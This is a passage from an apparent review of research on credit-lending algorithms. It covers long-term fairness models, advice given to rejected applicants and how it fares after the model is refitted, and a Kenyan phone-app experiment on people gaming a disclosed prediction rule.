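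Fifty points is a lot for one refusal, but it might reasonably represent what happens to someone who can't buy a car and loses a job as a result. The score also leaves out any good the borrower did with the money, so the change in score is only a rough guide to whether a loan helped.

### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues follow borrowers through one loan. They argue that over longer periods, changes in the economy might matter more than the lender's rule. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes Google software that repeats their lending problem over many rounds. It also reports that D'Amour and colleagues used the software and found that a lender can equalise true positive rates in every round without equalising them overall.

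A lender can approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in both groups each year, yet at different rates over the whole period, if the groups change at different times. Suppose the approval rate for these applicants is 50 percent in the first year and 90 percent in the second, in both groups. One group has 100 applicants who would repay in the first year and 20 in the second, and the other has 20 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 57 percent of them in the first group and 83 percent in the second.

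*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies how repeated lending decisions affect people's ability to repay in the long run. It calls people who can repay "qualified". The probability that someone will be qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the lender approves them, so the model has four such probabilities. Approval may give people a "leg-up", for example because the loan pays for training. It may also cause a "lack of motivation", because people who already have a loan see less reason to stay reliable.

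In this invented example, 30 percent of unqualified people become qualified after a refusal and 40 percent after an approval. Among qualified people, 80 percent stay qualified after a refusal and 90 percent after an approval. For the last column, the refusal and approval figures are swapped.

| Lender approves | Eventual share qualified with a leg-up | Eventual share qualified with a lack of motivation |
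|---|---|---|
| 80% of qualified, 20% of unqualified | 73% | 68% |
| 90% of qualified, 40% of unqualified | 76% | 65% |

Lending more freely helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for fairness rules. If two groups have the same scores when equally qualified but respond differently to decisions, both fairness rules narrow the gap between the groups when the leg-up effect dominates and widen it when the lack-of-motivation effect dominates. If the groups would have ended up equally qualified without a fairness rule, but equally qualified members of each group score differently, either rule creates a gap. These results apply when only one stable outcome is possible.

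Raising any of the four probabilities increases the eventual share of qualified people. A good explanation could raise the probabilities for refused applicants. In the leg-up example with the stricter lender, if advice raised the share of unqualified people who become qualified after being refused from 30 to 40 percent, the eventual share qualified would rise from 73 to 77 percent. Lending more freely would achieve slightly less and require riskier loans. If people responded by gaming, the four probabilities would stay the same, but scores would be a less accurate guide to who is qualified. The model leaves this out because it assumes that qualified and unqualified people keep the same distributions of scores.

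Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the FICO data, assuming a leg-up. When both groups responded alike to decisions, equal approval rates generally led Black and white borrowers to similar repayment rates. Liu and colleagues found that the same rule could lower Black borrowers' scores. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about default. With a leg-up, approving someone never makes them less likely to be qualified later, even if they default. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it.

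### Borrowers who choose whether to qualify

The four probabilities are fixed, so borrowers in that model don't respond to changes in the lender's rule. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, let people decide whether to pay to become qualified, for instance by taking a job-preparation class. If a loan is worth w, a person pays the cost C when

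w(TPR − FPR) > C.

TPR is the share of qualified people the lender approves, and FPR is the share of unqualified people it approves.

Suppose a loan is worth €200 to a borrower, and the lender approves 80 percent of qualified people and 30 percent of unqualified people. Becoming qualified is then worth €100. If the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly across people between €0 and €200, half of them will become qualified. Now suppose unqualified people learn to game the rule at no cost, and the lender approves 60 percent of them. Becoming qualified is then worth only €40, and only a fifth of people will do it. This is again a derivation, since the paper doesn't include gaming, but it suggests that explanations that help gamers can also discourage people who would otherwise have become good borrowers.

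The lender's expectations also affect whether people become qualified. If it refuses everyone because it believes hardly anyone is qualified, or approves everyone because it believes almost everyone is, people gain nothing by becoming qualified. Between these extremes, Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that the same group can have several stable outcomes, so a group that starts with few qualified people may stay that way while an otherwise identical group does well.

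Applying one rule to two groups can also produce cycles. Liu, Wilson and colleagues show this in a simple case where each group has a perfect rule, but no single rule is perfect for both. If a wrong approval costs the lender more than a correct one earns, as is normal in lending, the lender chooses the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified people. That group then has more reason to invest and overtakes the other, so the lender switches rules.

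One remedy is to subsidise the cost of becoming qualified. This subsidy pays for improvement, whereas the one in Hu and colleagues' model pays for gaming. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that it creates a better possible outcome for the group that receives it, though the group may not reach that outcome. In their simulation with FICO data, reducing the average cost for Black borrowers raised the share who qualified, but very large reductions made that share rise and fall in a cycle, with a lower average. Large subsidies for one group also reduced the share who qualified in other groups.

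Another remedy, using a separate rule for each group, works well when each rule is perfect, but rules based on credit scores can't be. In simulations with costs spread evenly, separate rules raised the share of qualified people among white and Asian borrowers and lowered it among Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than three percentage points. Liu, Wilson and colleagues warn against treating these simulations as policy advice. A careful borrower can still default because of a recession, and their model assumes that the lender knows its rule's error rates exactly, including for people it refused.

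*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) drops that last assumption in a simulation where scores run from 1 to 10. Fairness methods that used only the outcomes of approved applicants failed to correct unfairness in the whole population. A method that accounted for the missing outcomes was as fair as one given every outcome.

### When riskier loans pay off for the lender

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether a lender can end up better off by accepting lower profits now for the sake of fairness. They use a version of the model of Liu, Dean and colleagues in which a refusal can also lower a person's score. The same people then apply again under the same rule.

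A lender can benefit later from lending to people at or slightly below its break-even point. For example, a lender with a loss ratio of four expects no profit on a loan to an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If she repays, her score improves and her chance of repaying a second loan rises to 90 percent, so that loan has an expected profit of 0.5. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time at no further cost. The first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the lender's expected profit in the next round, compared with nothing if the lender refuses her, since her score will be no better when she returns. Because this gain is already positive at the break-even point, some of it remains for applicants slightly below.

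Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the FICO data, with a default costing the lender five times what a repayment earned. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. For fairness, the lender gave some weight to the refusal rate of Black applicants, the group it refused most often. With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. When a repayment added 75 points, every small weight on fairness was a mistake, because some larger weight was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants in the next round, and better for one of them. The smallest weight that avoided this put the threshold at about 580, or about 550 when a repayment added 150 points.

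Pursuing fairness benefits the lender only if its goal is to reduce refusals for the worse-off group. When it instead tried to equalize the two groups' refusal rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, from around 600 to as much as 700. It lost more on that larger group than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

These comparisons count only the second round, so they leave out what the lender lost on riskier loans in the first round. That loss is tiny for applicants just below the break-even point but could be large for those 75 points below it. The model also assumes that people with a given score always repay at the same rate, so any rise in score means a borrower is more likely to repay. If she reached the threshold by gaming the score, her true chance of repaying may be below 80 percent for both loans, and the second may lose money too.

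A lender can also appear to do better because its borrowers are doing worse. In one experiment by Valdrighi and colleagues, repaying a loan added no points to a borrower's score, while defaulting still removed 150. They judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions, which counts refusing a good borrower as an error. Lending to more Black applicants led to more defaults and lower scores, and the lender then correctly refused more of them. Its accuracy rose while their average chance of repaying fell. When Valdrighi and colleagues counted only profits and losses on actual loans, the apparent gain disappeared. Similarly, in Tsoy and colleagues' model, a forecast improved because it made people more likely to default.

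### How far the models can be compared

Creager (2019) observes that the models in this field usually have a similar structure but share few assumptions. For example, whether equal approval rates help or hurt Black borrowers depends on what a model assumes about default, which none of these papers measured. *FairSense* (2025), a simulation tool, takes its settings from earlier studies and varies several at once. In its lending case, long-run fairness depended on both the rule the bank used and how much the bank earned and lost.

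Most of these models also keep the pool of applicants fixed. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) lets each group apply more or less often depending on how the lender has treated it, and lets people who repay build up wealth. Changes in who applies matter for explanations because people who learn exactly why a lender refused them may come back better prepared or stop applying. Lenders' existing data can't show which effects are largest, because a typical credit dataset is a snapshot taken under one approval rule. To measure long-term harm directly, a lender would have to use rules that it expects to hurt people, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending law.

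## Simulations: advice to rejected applicants, then a refitted model

Researchers can still start a simulation from a snapshot of old loans. They train a model on it, work out advice for the rejected applicants, and change those applicants' records as if they had followed the advice. They then refit the model and count how many of these applicants would now get a loan.

### Early findings

The first simulations involved models that changed for reasons other than borrowers' responses to advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, used the original and corrected versions of a public set of German credit records. They trained a model on the original records, generated advice for the applicants it rejected, and then trained the same type of model on the corrected records.

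The share of advice that failed ranged from 0 to 100 percent. With logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, the second model rejected at most 8 percent of applicants who had followed the advice. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it rejected at least 35 percent, and it rejected 96 percent when the advice came from a method that uses a causal model. None of the models classified more than 75 percent of applicants correctly.

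Rawal and colleagues also prove that advice that asks for smaller changes is more likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the threshold. Suppose people who follow the advice end up an average of ten points above the threshold, with most of them closer than that, and the refit raises the threshold by five points. Under their formula for linear models, 1 − e^(−5/10), or 39 percent, will miss the new threshold. With an average margin of 20 points, 22 percent will. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method for finding advice that would still work after a chosen range of changes to the model, and tested it on lending data.

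Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues studied changes that the advice itself causes in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023). They used several datasets, including GiveMeSomeCredit and records of credit card defaults. In each of 50 rounds, 5 percent of the remaining bad risks received advice and followed it exactly, and the researchers then trained the model further on the new data. On the card data, the model's F-score, a measure of how well it identifies one class of borrowers, fell by more than ten percentage points on average. The test sample contained only people who had never received advice, so the fall shows how much worse the model had become at judging them.

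This result depends on Altmeyer and colleagues counting everyone who follows the advice as creditworthy from then on. The training data therefore contain many supposedly good borrowers just past the model's threshold, and each refit moves the threshold towards weaker applicants. A lender would make the same mistake if it refitted on open loans and counted each one as good until it defaulted. If it waited for the loans' outcomes instead, it might find that these borrowers weren't creditworthy and become stricter.

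They also tried more demanding advice, such as steering people towards the average good borrower instead of the nearest acceptable file. This reduced the changes in the model considerably on artificial data but less clearly on real data.

In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulate people applying repeatedly for a limited number of places. The highest scorers get a place and leave, and the rest receive advice based on the current cut-off. By the time they reapply, others have also followed advice and new applicants have arrived. People may also do more or less than advised, or nothing. Fonseca and colleagues measure reliability as the probability that someone who acted on the advice then succeeds, and find it high in only a few of the settings they tried.

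Advice can make a lender's decisions less accurate even when everyone who follows it becomes more likely to repay. According to König and colleagues, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven showed in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2024) that even the best possible classifier typically loses accuracy when the people it rejects are offered recourse, meaning advice on how to get accepted. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. If it refuses people with a 10 percent chance, it is wrong about one in ten of them. If advice raises their chance to 50 percent, the lender approves them and is wrong about half. More of them can now repay, but it is harder for the lender to predict which ones will.

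Most lenders require a much higher chance of repayment. With a threshold of 80 percent, the lender would be wrong about only a fifth of the applicants who barely reach it. Its accuracy would therefore improve if those applicants' original chance of repayment had been above 20 percent.

### When advice stops working because people follow it

König and colleagues study when recourse still works after applicants follow it and the lender refits the model. They call recourse performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts everyone whom the first model would have accepted after following the advice, regardless of what share of the new data comes from people who followed it. This is a weaker requirement than performative stability, because the model may change as long as it keeps accepting these people.

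Recourse meets the requirement if applicants who reached a given file by following advice repay as often as applicants who already had the same file. A lender that knows an applicant's file then can't predict her repayment any better by learning that she followed advice.

König and colleagues distinguish features that cause creditworthiness from features that are effects of it. A steady income is a cause, for example, while a record of punctual payments is largely an effect. They prove that, if no hidden factor influences several variables at once, recourse can fail only if the lender's decision or advice depends on effects, or if the lender advises people to change effects.

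In their example of the first problem, a company invites people to interview for a software job if they have at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. Half of applicants have a relevant degree. Being qualified also depends on a hidden trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but people without a degree are active there only if they are qualified.

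| Applicant's file | Share qualified | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 55% | Invite |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 100% | Invite |
| No degree, not active | 0% | Refuse |

The company advises everyone it refuses to get a degree. The degree is a real improvement, since it lowers the autonomy a person needs to be qualified. But everyone in the refused group has autonomy below 0.55, and the degree helps only those above 0.45. The share of the group who become qualified is 0.10/0.55, or 18 percent.

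These people now have the same file as the original degree holders, 55 percent of whom are qualified. If a fifth of the people with that file got it by following the advice, the share who are qualified is

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18% = 47.6%.

(The paper reports 48.4 percent, but its formula gives 47.6.) The refitted model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one and never received advice.

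The advice failed because the company had been able to infer something about autonomy from GitHub activity, and getting a degree hid that information. Similarly, when a borrower improves only partially in the earlier card-balance example, the lowered balance can hide an unsteady job.

Their example of the second problem is a psychiatric hospital that decides whether a patient may spend a day outside. It uses the patient's general risk score and a short examination of their mood that day. If patients learn to give better answers, the examination becomes a weaker sign of risk, and the refitted model relies more on the general score. Patients with an unfavourable general score are then refused even though they changed their answers as advised. Marta's use of her brother's money is a similar case.

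According to König and colleagues, advising applicants to change only causes is safe if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the hidden influences are drawn afresh before each application, like the weather on the day of the hospital's decision. That is unlikely in credit, since a person's habits and job security rarely change completely in a few months. The second is that an applicant's new file is as informative about the hidden influences as the old one was. This holds in many standard models, including linear ones in which the hidden influences add to the visible ones. It fails in the degree example because all degree holders are active on GitHub, whatever their autonomy.

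### Three kinds of recourse compared

König and colleagues then compare three ways of generating advice. A counterfactual explanation describes the file closest to the applicant's own that the model would accept. Causal recourse recommends the easiest action likely to lead to acceptance, taking into account how changing one feature affects others. Improvement-focused causal recourse instead recommends the easiest action likely to make the applicant qualified, which should usually lead to acceptance if the model is accurate.

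They tested these methods in five artificial settings and one based on college data, each with one cause and one effect. In the college setting, the model predicts whether a student's first-year grades will be in the upper half. All refused applicants follow their advice exactly, and one third of the refitted model's training data comes from people who followed advice. The table shows how many percentage points lower these applicants' acceptance rate is under the refitted model than under the original. Where a row has two figures for causal recourse, they come from two versions of the method.

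| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden influences added | 94 | 90 and 93 | 0 |
| Linear, hidden influences multiplied | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden influences added | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden influences multiplied | 1 | 1 and 16 | 0 |
| Cubed relationships | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College data | 81 | 79 and 81 | 0 |

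The fourth row is an exception. People who followed counterfactual explanations were 16 percentage points less likely to be qualified than others with the same file, yet the refitted model accepted nearly all of them. Concept shift makes advice fail only if the shift pushes people below the acceptance threshold.

The large falls in the other rows partly reflect how König and colleagues set up the test. They made effects easier to change than causes, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse always recommended changing the effect. If the cause had been easier to change, these methods might have given the same advice as improvement-focused recourse. The college responses are also simulated, using an assumed causal graph and a linear model fitted to the real records.

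None of the experiments use loan data, so they show how badly advice can fail when everyone takes an easy way to look qualified, but not how often a lender's advice would fail.

Each causal method has two versions. One requires a full causal model, which lets the lender infer an applicant's hidden traits from her file. The other requires only a graph of what causes what, and uses averages for similar people. The two versions of improvement-focused recourse did equally well in the experiments, but they would give different estimates in the degree example. With the full model, the lender would correctly estimate that a refused applicant has an 18 percent chance of becoming qualified by getting a degree. With only the graph, it would estimate 55 percent, the figure for degree holders in general. A lender that wanted its advice to have at least an even chance of working would then tell her to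 spend years on a degree that would probably not make her qualified.

### Retraining when one change leads to another

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, combine a causal model with repeated retraining. Their lender predicts a score from a weighted sum of features, w·x, and recommends the action a that maximises

w·(x + Δx(a)) − (1/κ) aᵀCa.

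Here Δx(a) is the total change in the applicant's features, including indirect changes, C contains the costs of different actions, and κ sets how cheap action is overall. The best action is

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹G w,

where the matrix G describes how a change in each feature spreads to the others.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income and savings, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose also that each extra unit of income adds half a unit to savings, that changing savings directly costs twice as much as changing income, and that κ is 2. An extra unit of income raises the score by 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 points, the same as an extra unit of savings. With cost coefficients of 1 and 2, the lender recommends raising income by 0.4 units and savings by 0.2. Savings rise by 0.4 in total, because the extra income adds another 0.2.

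The applicant's score rises by 0.24. If only income affects repayment, and each unit of income adds 0.3 points, her true score rises by 0.12. Half of the predicted gain is not real, even though the lender took the link between income and savings into account. The lender would also need to know how each action affects repayment to see this.

In each round of retraining, the lender starts with a sample of people as they were before any advice, changes their features and outcomes as the current model's advice would, and fits a new model to the result. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this process converges if κ < γ/(βΛ), where γ and β are the curvature and smoothness in Perdomo and colleagues' condition. Λ is larger when actions are easier to take, their effects spread further through the features, or they influence the outcome more. Real improvement also changes the data, so it can make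 retraining harder to stabilise.

The simulations tested the method on artificial loan data with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the artificial data, retraining converged when κ was small but not when it was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it converged within a few rounds at every value tested. The proof covers only values of κ up to about 0.00000001, so it has almost no bearing on either result.

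Retraining may have failed on the artificial data because the model omits a constant term, the base score that every applicant starts with. The best action doesn't depend on the applicant's own file, so everyone's features shift by the same amount, and so do their outcomes. With a constant term, a refit that minimises squared error would correct for the whole shift by changing that constant and would leave the weights alone. Retraining would then settle after one refit, however large κ was. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the algebra.

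The outcomes also differ from real repayment. For the Taiwanese clients, Avasarala and colleagues replaced the record of who defaulted with probabilities from a logistic regression on the same features. They describe this outcome as the probability of default, although the advice is designed to raise it. The printed formula for the artificial data has the same problem, since the approval score falls as income and savings rise. The reversed sign may have little effect on whether retraining settles, but the experiments can't show how well the advice would work for borrowers.

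### Competition for a limited number of loans

Advice can fail even if the lender never refits its model. Suppose a lender can make two loans and has five applicants with scores of 700, 690, 660, 640 and 620. It sets its cut-off at 680 and tells the three applicants it rejects to reach that score. They do, by raising their scores 20, 40 and 60 points, but the loans still go to the applicants with 700 and 690. If the three reach 695 instead, they displace the applicant with 690 but compete for a single loan.

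*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this problem with a fixed scoring model and a cut-off that rises when more people reach it. In most of the experiments, the lender can accept 40 percent of applicants, so at most two-thirds of the 60 percent it refuses could succeed later, and only if they displaced everyone it had accepted. People who were advised to reach the original cut-off put in effort, but their acceptance rate was hardly higher than that of people who did nothing.

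Jabbari proposes a method that predicts how far the cut-off will rise and chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. Personal targets led to the highest acceptance rates but often required nearly as much effort as people could manage. A single higher target for everyone usually made better use of effort when the lender aimed for a low or moderate success rate.

In a test on the German credit records, 31 percent of refused applicants succeeded when all of them followed the advice. When only half did, total effort fell by half but 21 percent still succeeded. Those who followed the advice had a better chance because fewer others did.

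The benefits can also be uneven. On census data about income, Jabbari's method gave advice to 84 percent of eligible refused men but only 67 percent of eligible refused women. Acceptance rose by 23 percentage points for refused men and 11 for refused women. The method accounts only for total effort and success, so nothing in it prevents such a gap.

How much this matters for credit depends on whether loans are limited. A lender with a fixed amount to lend, or one that keeps its approval rate constant, has reason to refuse a good applicant because others have improved, but a lender that approves everyone above its break-even point does not. Jabbari also assumes that people who change their file to match a given one are as qualified as those who already had it, and studies only one round of advice.

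### Recommending only what causes repayment

König and colleagues conclude that lenders should recommend only actions that make people more creditworthy and should not rely on standard counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. In Marta's case, the lender would advise her to pay off debt from her income instead of giving her a target for her balances.

To follow this recommendation, a lender needs causal knowledge that the simulations assume and that Miller and colleagues found missing from old loan records. König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rarely available, and Avasarala and colleagues leave learning the causal graph to future work. A lender with the wrong graph might confidently give harmful advice, such as telling people to empty their savings to pay down their credit cards.

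Even correct causal knowledge may not be enough. In the degree example, the company recommends a change that makes some people qualified, yet its refitted model still rejects them all. A lender can rule this out by removing effects from the model, so that they influence neither the decision nor the advice. But it would then lose much of what predicts repayment, probably including whether people have paid their bills on time. König and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy could be large.

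American lenders also can't limit their notices to causes, because they must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender could add a recommendation about Marta's debts, but she would still learn which signs the lender looks for.

More useful advice may also be harder to follow. The nearest acceptable file is by definition the one that takes the least effort to reach, and an action that makes someone a reliable borrower may take much more effort or be impossible for them. A lender that recommended only actions that lead to real improvement might have nothing to suggest to some of the people it refuses.

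In these simulations, the researchers can calculate what happens to everyone who follows the advice, including people the lender would refuse again. A real lender could test its advice by giving different recommendations to randomly chosen groups of refused applicants and comparing how they repay. For a fair comparison, it would have to lend to some people who still fell short of its threshold. It would then have to wait for the results while other applicants kept following the old advice.

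## Experiments: people told the rule or shown their score

The applicants in those simulations followed advice because researchers programmed them to. Experiments with real people can show how many respond, how far they go, and whether they game the rule or improve. In Kenya, researchers paid people according to how they used their phones and told some of them the formula. Disclosing it made its predictions noticeably worse. In the United States, a student-loan company told randomly chosen customers by email that they could look up their credit scores. These borrowers changed only a little, and mostly for the better.

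### A phone app that imitates a lender

Digital lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to partly from records of calls, texts and app use. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) cite a 2018 estimate that 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. They also retell a Bloomberg story about a man who studied one lender's approvals for months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Their experiment tests how well a decision rule based on phone use works when ordinary users know the rule.

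Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app called Smart Sensing that tracked more than 1,000 features of phone use and paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones through the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Each Wednesday, participants could open the app to see that week's challenge, and a week later they received their earnings by mobile money.

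In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, so their records showed their normal habits. In other weeks during the first part of the study, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text they sent after 6 pm. The researchers chose the rates at random and made some of them negative, so a participant might lose money for each call she received.

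In the last eight weeks of the experiment, the app paid people according to a prediction about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see how different numbers of calls and texts would change their payment, much as Marta could with a score simulator.

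### How easily people change a habit

The random payments for single behaviours allowed Björkegren and colleagues to estimate how easily people change each one. In their model, a participant has a natural level x₀ of some behaviour, such as the number of texts she sends in an ordinary week. Moving away from that level costs her money or effort, and the cost rises with the square of the distance. If the app pays b cents per action, she chooses the level x that maximises

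b·x − (c/2)(x − x₀)²,

which is

x = x₀ + b/c.

The number c is the manipulation cost. Control weeks give x₀, and c comes from how far people move from x₀ in paid weeks at different rates of pay. For texts sent, c is 0.035, so paying one cent per text leads to about 29 extra texts a week (1/0.035). For calls made, c is 0.48, so the same rate leads to only about two extra calls. Calls received are even harder to change, because someone else has to make them. Payment hardly changed the average length of a person's evening calls.

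Some payments also changed behavior they didn't target. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers left most such effects out of the cost estimates because they were too imprecise to use. They also found that people responded roughly in proportion to the payment, an assumption of the model, though people seemed to react less to penalties than to rewards.

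People also differed in how easily they changed their behaviour. The model divides each person's costs by her gaming ability γ, so her response becomes γb/c. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Training a rule on the behaviour it will cause

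The standard way to train a rule is to choose a base payment a and a weight b for each feature so that the average of

(y − a − b·x₀)²

is as small as possible. Here y is the payment that a person's true income, or other characteristic, should earn her. This works if people keep their habits after the rule comes into use. The robust method replaces those habits with the behaviour that the rule itself will cause, and minimises the average of

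(y − a − b·(x₀ + γb/c))².

A larger weight b makes more use of the information in a feature but also gives people more reason to change it. Each person's ability γ isn't known in advance, so the method averages over the spread of abilities found in the first part of the study.

Most of the harm comes from differences in people's ability to game the rule. If everyone had the same ability, a lower base payment would cancel out everyone's gains. When abilities differ, a high prediction can reflect either a high income or a talent for gaming. People's responses differ most on features that are easy to change on average, so the robust method usually gives those features less weight.

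Gaming can make the data more informative when the people a lender is looking for find it easier to change a feature, because a big change is then a good sign in itself. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) demonstrate this with simulated people in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. When the people being sought gamed more easily, gaming reduced the standard rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and the robust rule's error was 10.4. When the others gamed more easily, the standard rule's error rose to 80.1 and the robust rule's was 29.5. Something similar could happen with card balances, since a borrower who can pay off $2,300 in a week probably has money to spare.

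### The income rule

The appendix also gives the two rules for predicting income, recalculated with the final cost estimates. The ideal payment was $10 for anyone at or above the 90th percentile of income and proportionally less for everyone else. Each rule could use at most three features.

| Feature (per week) | Change in behaviour for each cent of reward | Weight in the standard rule | Weight in the robust rule |
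|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.50 cents | −0.10 cents |
| Texts received | 27 | +0.14 cents | not used |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 18 | not used | −0.12 cents |
| Calls made | 2 | +0.66 cents | +0.53 cents |
| Base payment | | $2.96 | $3.02 |

The standard rule deducts half a cent for each text sent, because participants with higher incomes tended to send fewer texts in the control weeks. But texting less is one of the easiest changes a person can make. The robust rule cuts that penalty by four-fifths, drops texts received as a factor, and relies mainly on calls.

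Björkegren and colleagues compare the rules by their root mean squared error, a typical gap between what a rule pays people and what it should have paid them.

| | Predicted error if the rule is hidden | Predicted error if the rule is disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust rule | $3.58 | $3.59 |

The robust rule is about one cent less accurate when nobody knows the formula, but it avoids nearly all of the loss when everybody knows it.

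The estimated costs also show that the loss comes from very unequal gains. A participant with a γ of 1 who sees the standard rule would send about 14 fewer texts, get 4 more and make one more call, for a total gain of 8.5 cents. If everyone gained that much, the error would rise by less than a cent. Assuming that gains are unrelated to income, for the error to rise to $3.88 it would take something like one person in twenty gaining nearly $7 while nobody else gained anything. The robust rule cuts the gain at every level of ability to about an eighth, so even the most skilled gamers can't distort it much.

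Neither rule predicted income well. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income among these fairly similar participants, so a rule that ignored their phones and paid everyone the same average amount would have had an error of roughly $3.60. The model predicts that the ordinary rule would be less accurate than this once disclosed, and that the robust rule would be barely more accurate.

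A lender could also get much of the protection more simply, by letting the standard method choose only from the half of the features that are hardest to change. Its predicted error was then $3.60 whether the rule was hidden or disclosed, about a cent worse than the disclosed robust rule. This still requires knowing which features are hard to change, but a rough idea may be enough. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers who had never seen the experiment, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. A robust rule based on these guesses had a predicted error of $3.64 when disclosed.

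### What happened when participants saw the formula

In the last eight weeks, the researchers used earlier versions of these rules, along with rules for predicting other characteristics, such as marital status, technical skill and intelligence test performance. The table shows the measured errors, averaged across all the rules.

| | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
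| Robust rules | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rules' error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rules had 9.3 percent more error than the hidden standard rules and 11 percent more than the hidden robust rules. The 23 and 9.3 percent figures come from the 2025 paper by Björkegren and colleagues, and the errors in the 2026 appendix match them. A 2023 version of the study put the same increases at 17 and 6 percent. The standard errors are large, at 5.9 percentage points for the 23 percent increase and 4.2 for the 9.3 percent increase.

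For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's measured error from $3.55 to $3.68, while the robust rule's error fell from $3.53 to $3.48. Each figure comes from only 74 to 90 weekly records, and the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be chance. Across all outcomes combined, the robust rules' advantage under disclosure is statistically significant.

In this setting, hiding the formula made it harder for participants to game, at least for a week at a time. Participants whom the app invited to look like high earners without showing them the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although these changes were imprecise. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts, again with wide margins of error. Across all the rules, 39 percent of average changes in behaviour went in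 the rewarded direction when the formula was hidden, compared with 75 percent when it was disclosed.

Before disclosing a robust rule, Björkegren and colleagues predicted that disclosure would reduce its performance by 9.8 percent, close to the measured 9.3 percent. Their model was much less accurate for the standard rules, predicting an average error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. It apparently greatly overestimated how much the most skilled gamers would manipulate their behavior. The robust rules therefore guarded against more gaming than occurred, but they still performed better than the standard ones.

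The cost of transparency is less certain than the advantage of the robust rules. Many participants had already earned money for changing some of the same behaviours, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. Among the remaining participants, the disclosed robust rules still had smaller errors than the disclosed standard ones ($4.11 against $4.68). But both types now had larger errors when hidden than when disclosed ($4.41 for the robust rules and $5.12 for the standard ones). The figures for the hidden rules are too imprecise to show that disclosure helped, though the 23 percent does depend on which participants are included.

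The choice of outcomes may also have made the loss look bigger than it usually is. The researchers preferred characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are easier to game.

They also used their cost estimates to simulate what happens if a company keeps retraining a standard rule instead of anticipating responses. The retrained rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for the intelligence test the rule ended up less accurate than before any retraining. A lender that refits every two years would need about eight years to get close to the robust rule, and would then have to know to stop retraining.

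### Rewards instead of loans

The experiment measured only gaming. The researchers had recorded participants' incomes at the start, and sending fewer texts doesn't change anyone's income. Nobody borrowed, so there was no repayment or default to measure. The estimates show how easily people change a feature, but not whether changing it makes them better borrowers, the causal question Miller and colleagues raised. A lender that used the method on card balances would treat Marta's extra shifts as something to guard against.

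The payments also differed from loans. Average payouts were similar in size to a typical Kenyan digital loan of the time, about $4.80, but participants could keep the money, whereas a borrower gains much less because she has to repay the loan with interest. A lender also usually approves or rejects applicants at a threshold, while the app paid a little more for every small change. An applicant just below a threshold may try much harder than a participant who can earn half a cent by not sending a text, and an applicant far below it may not try at all.

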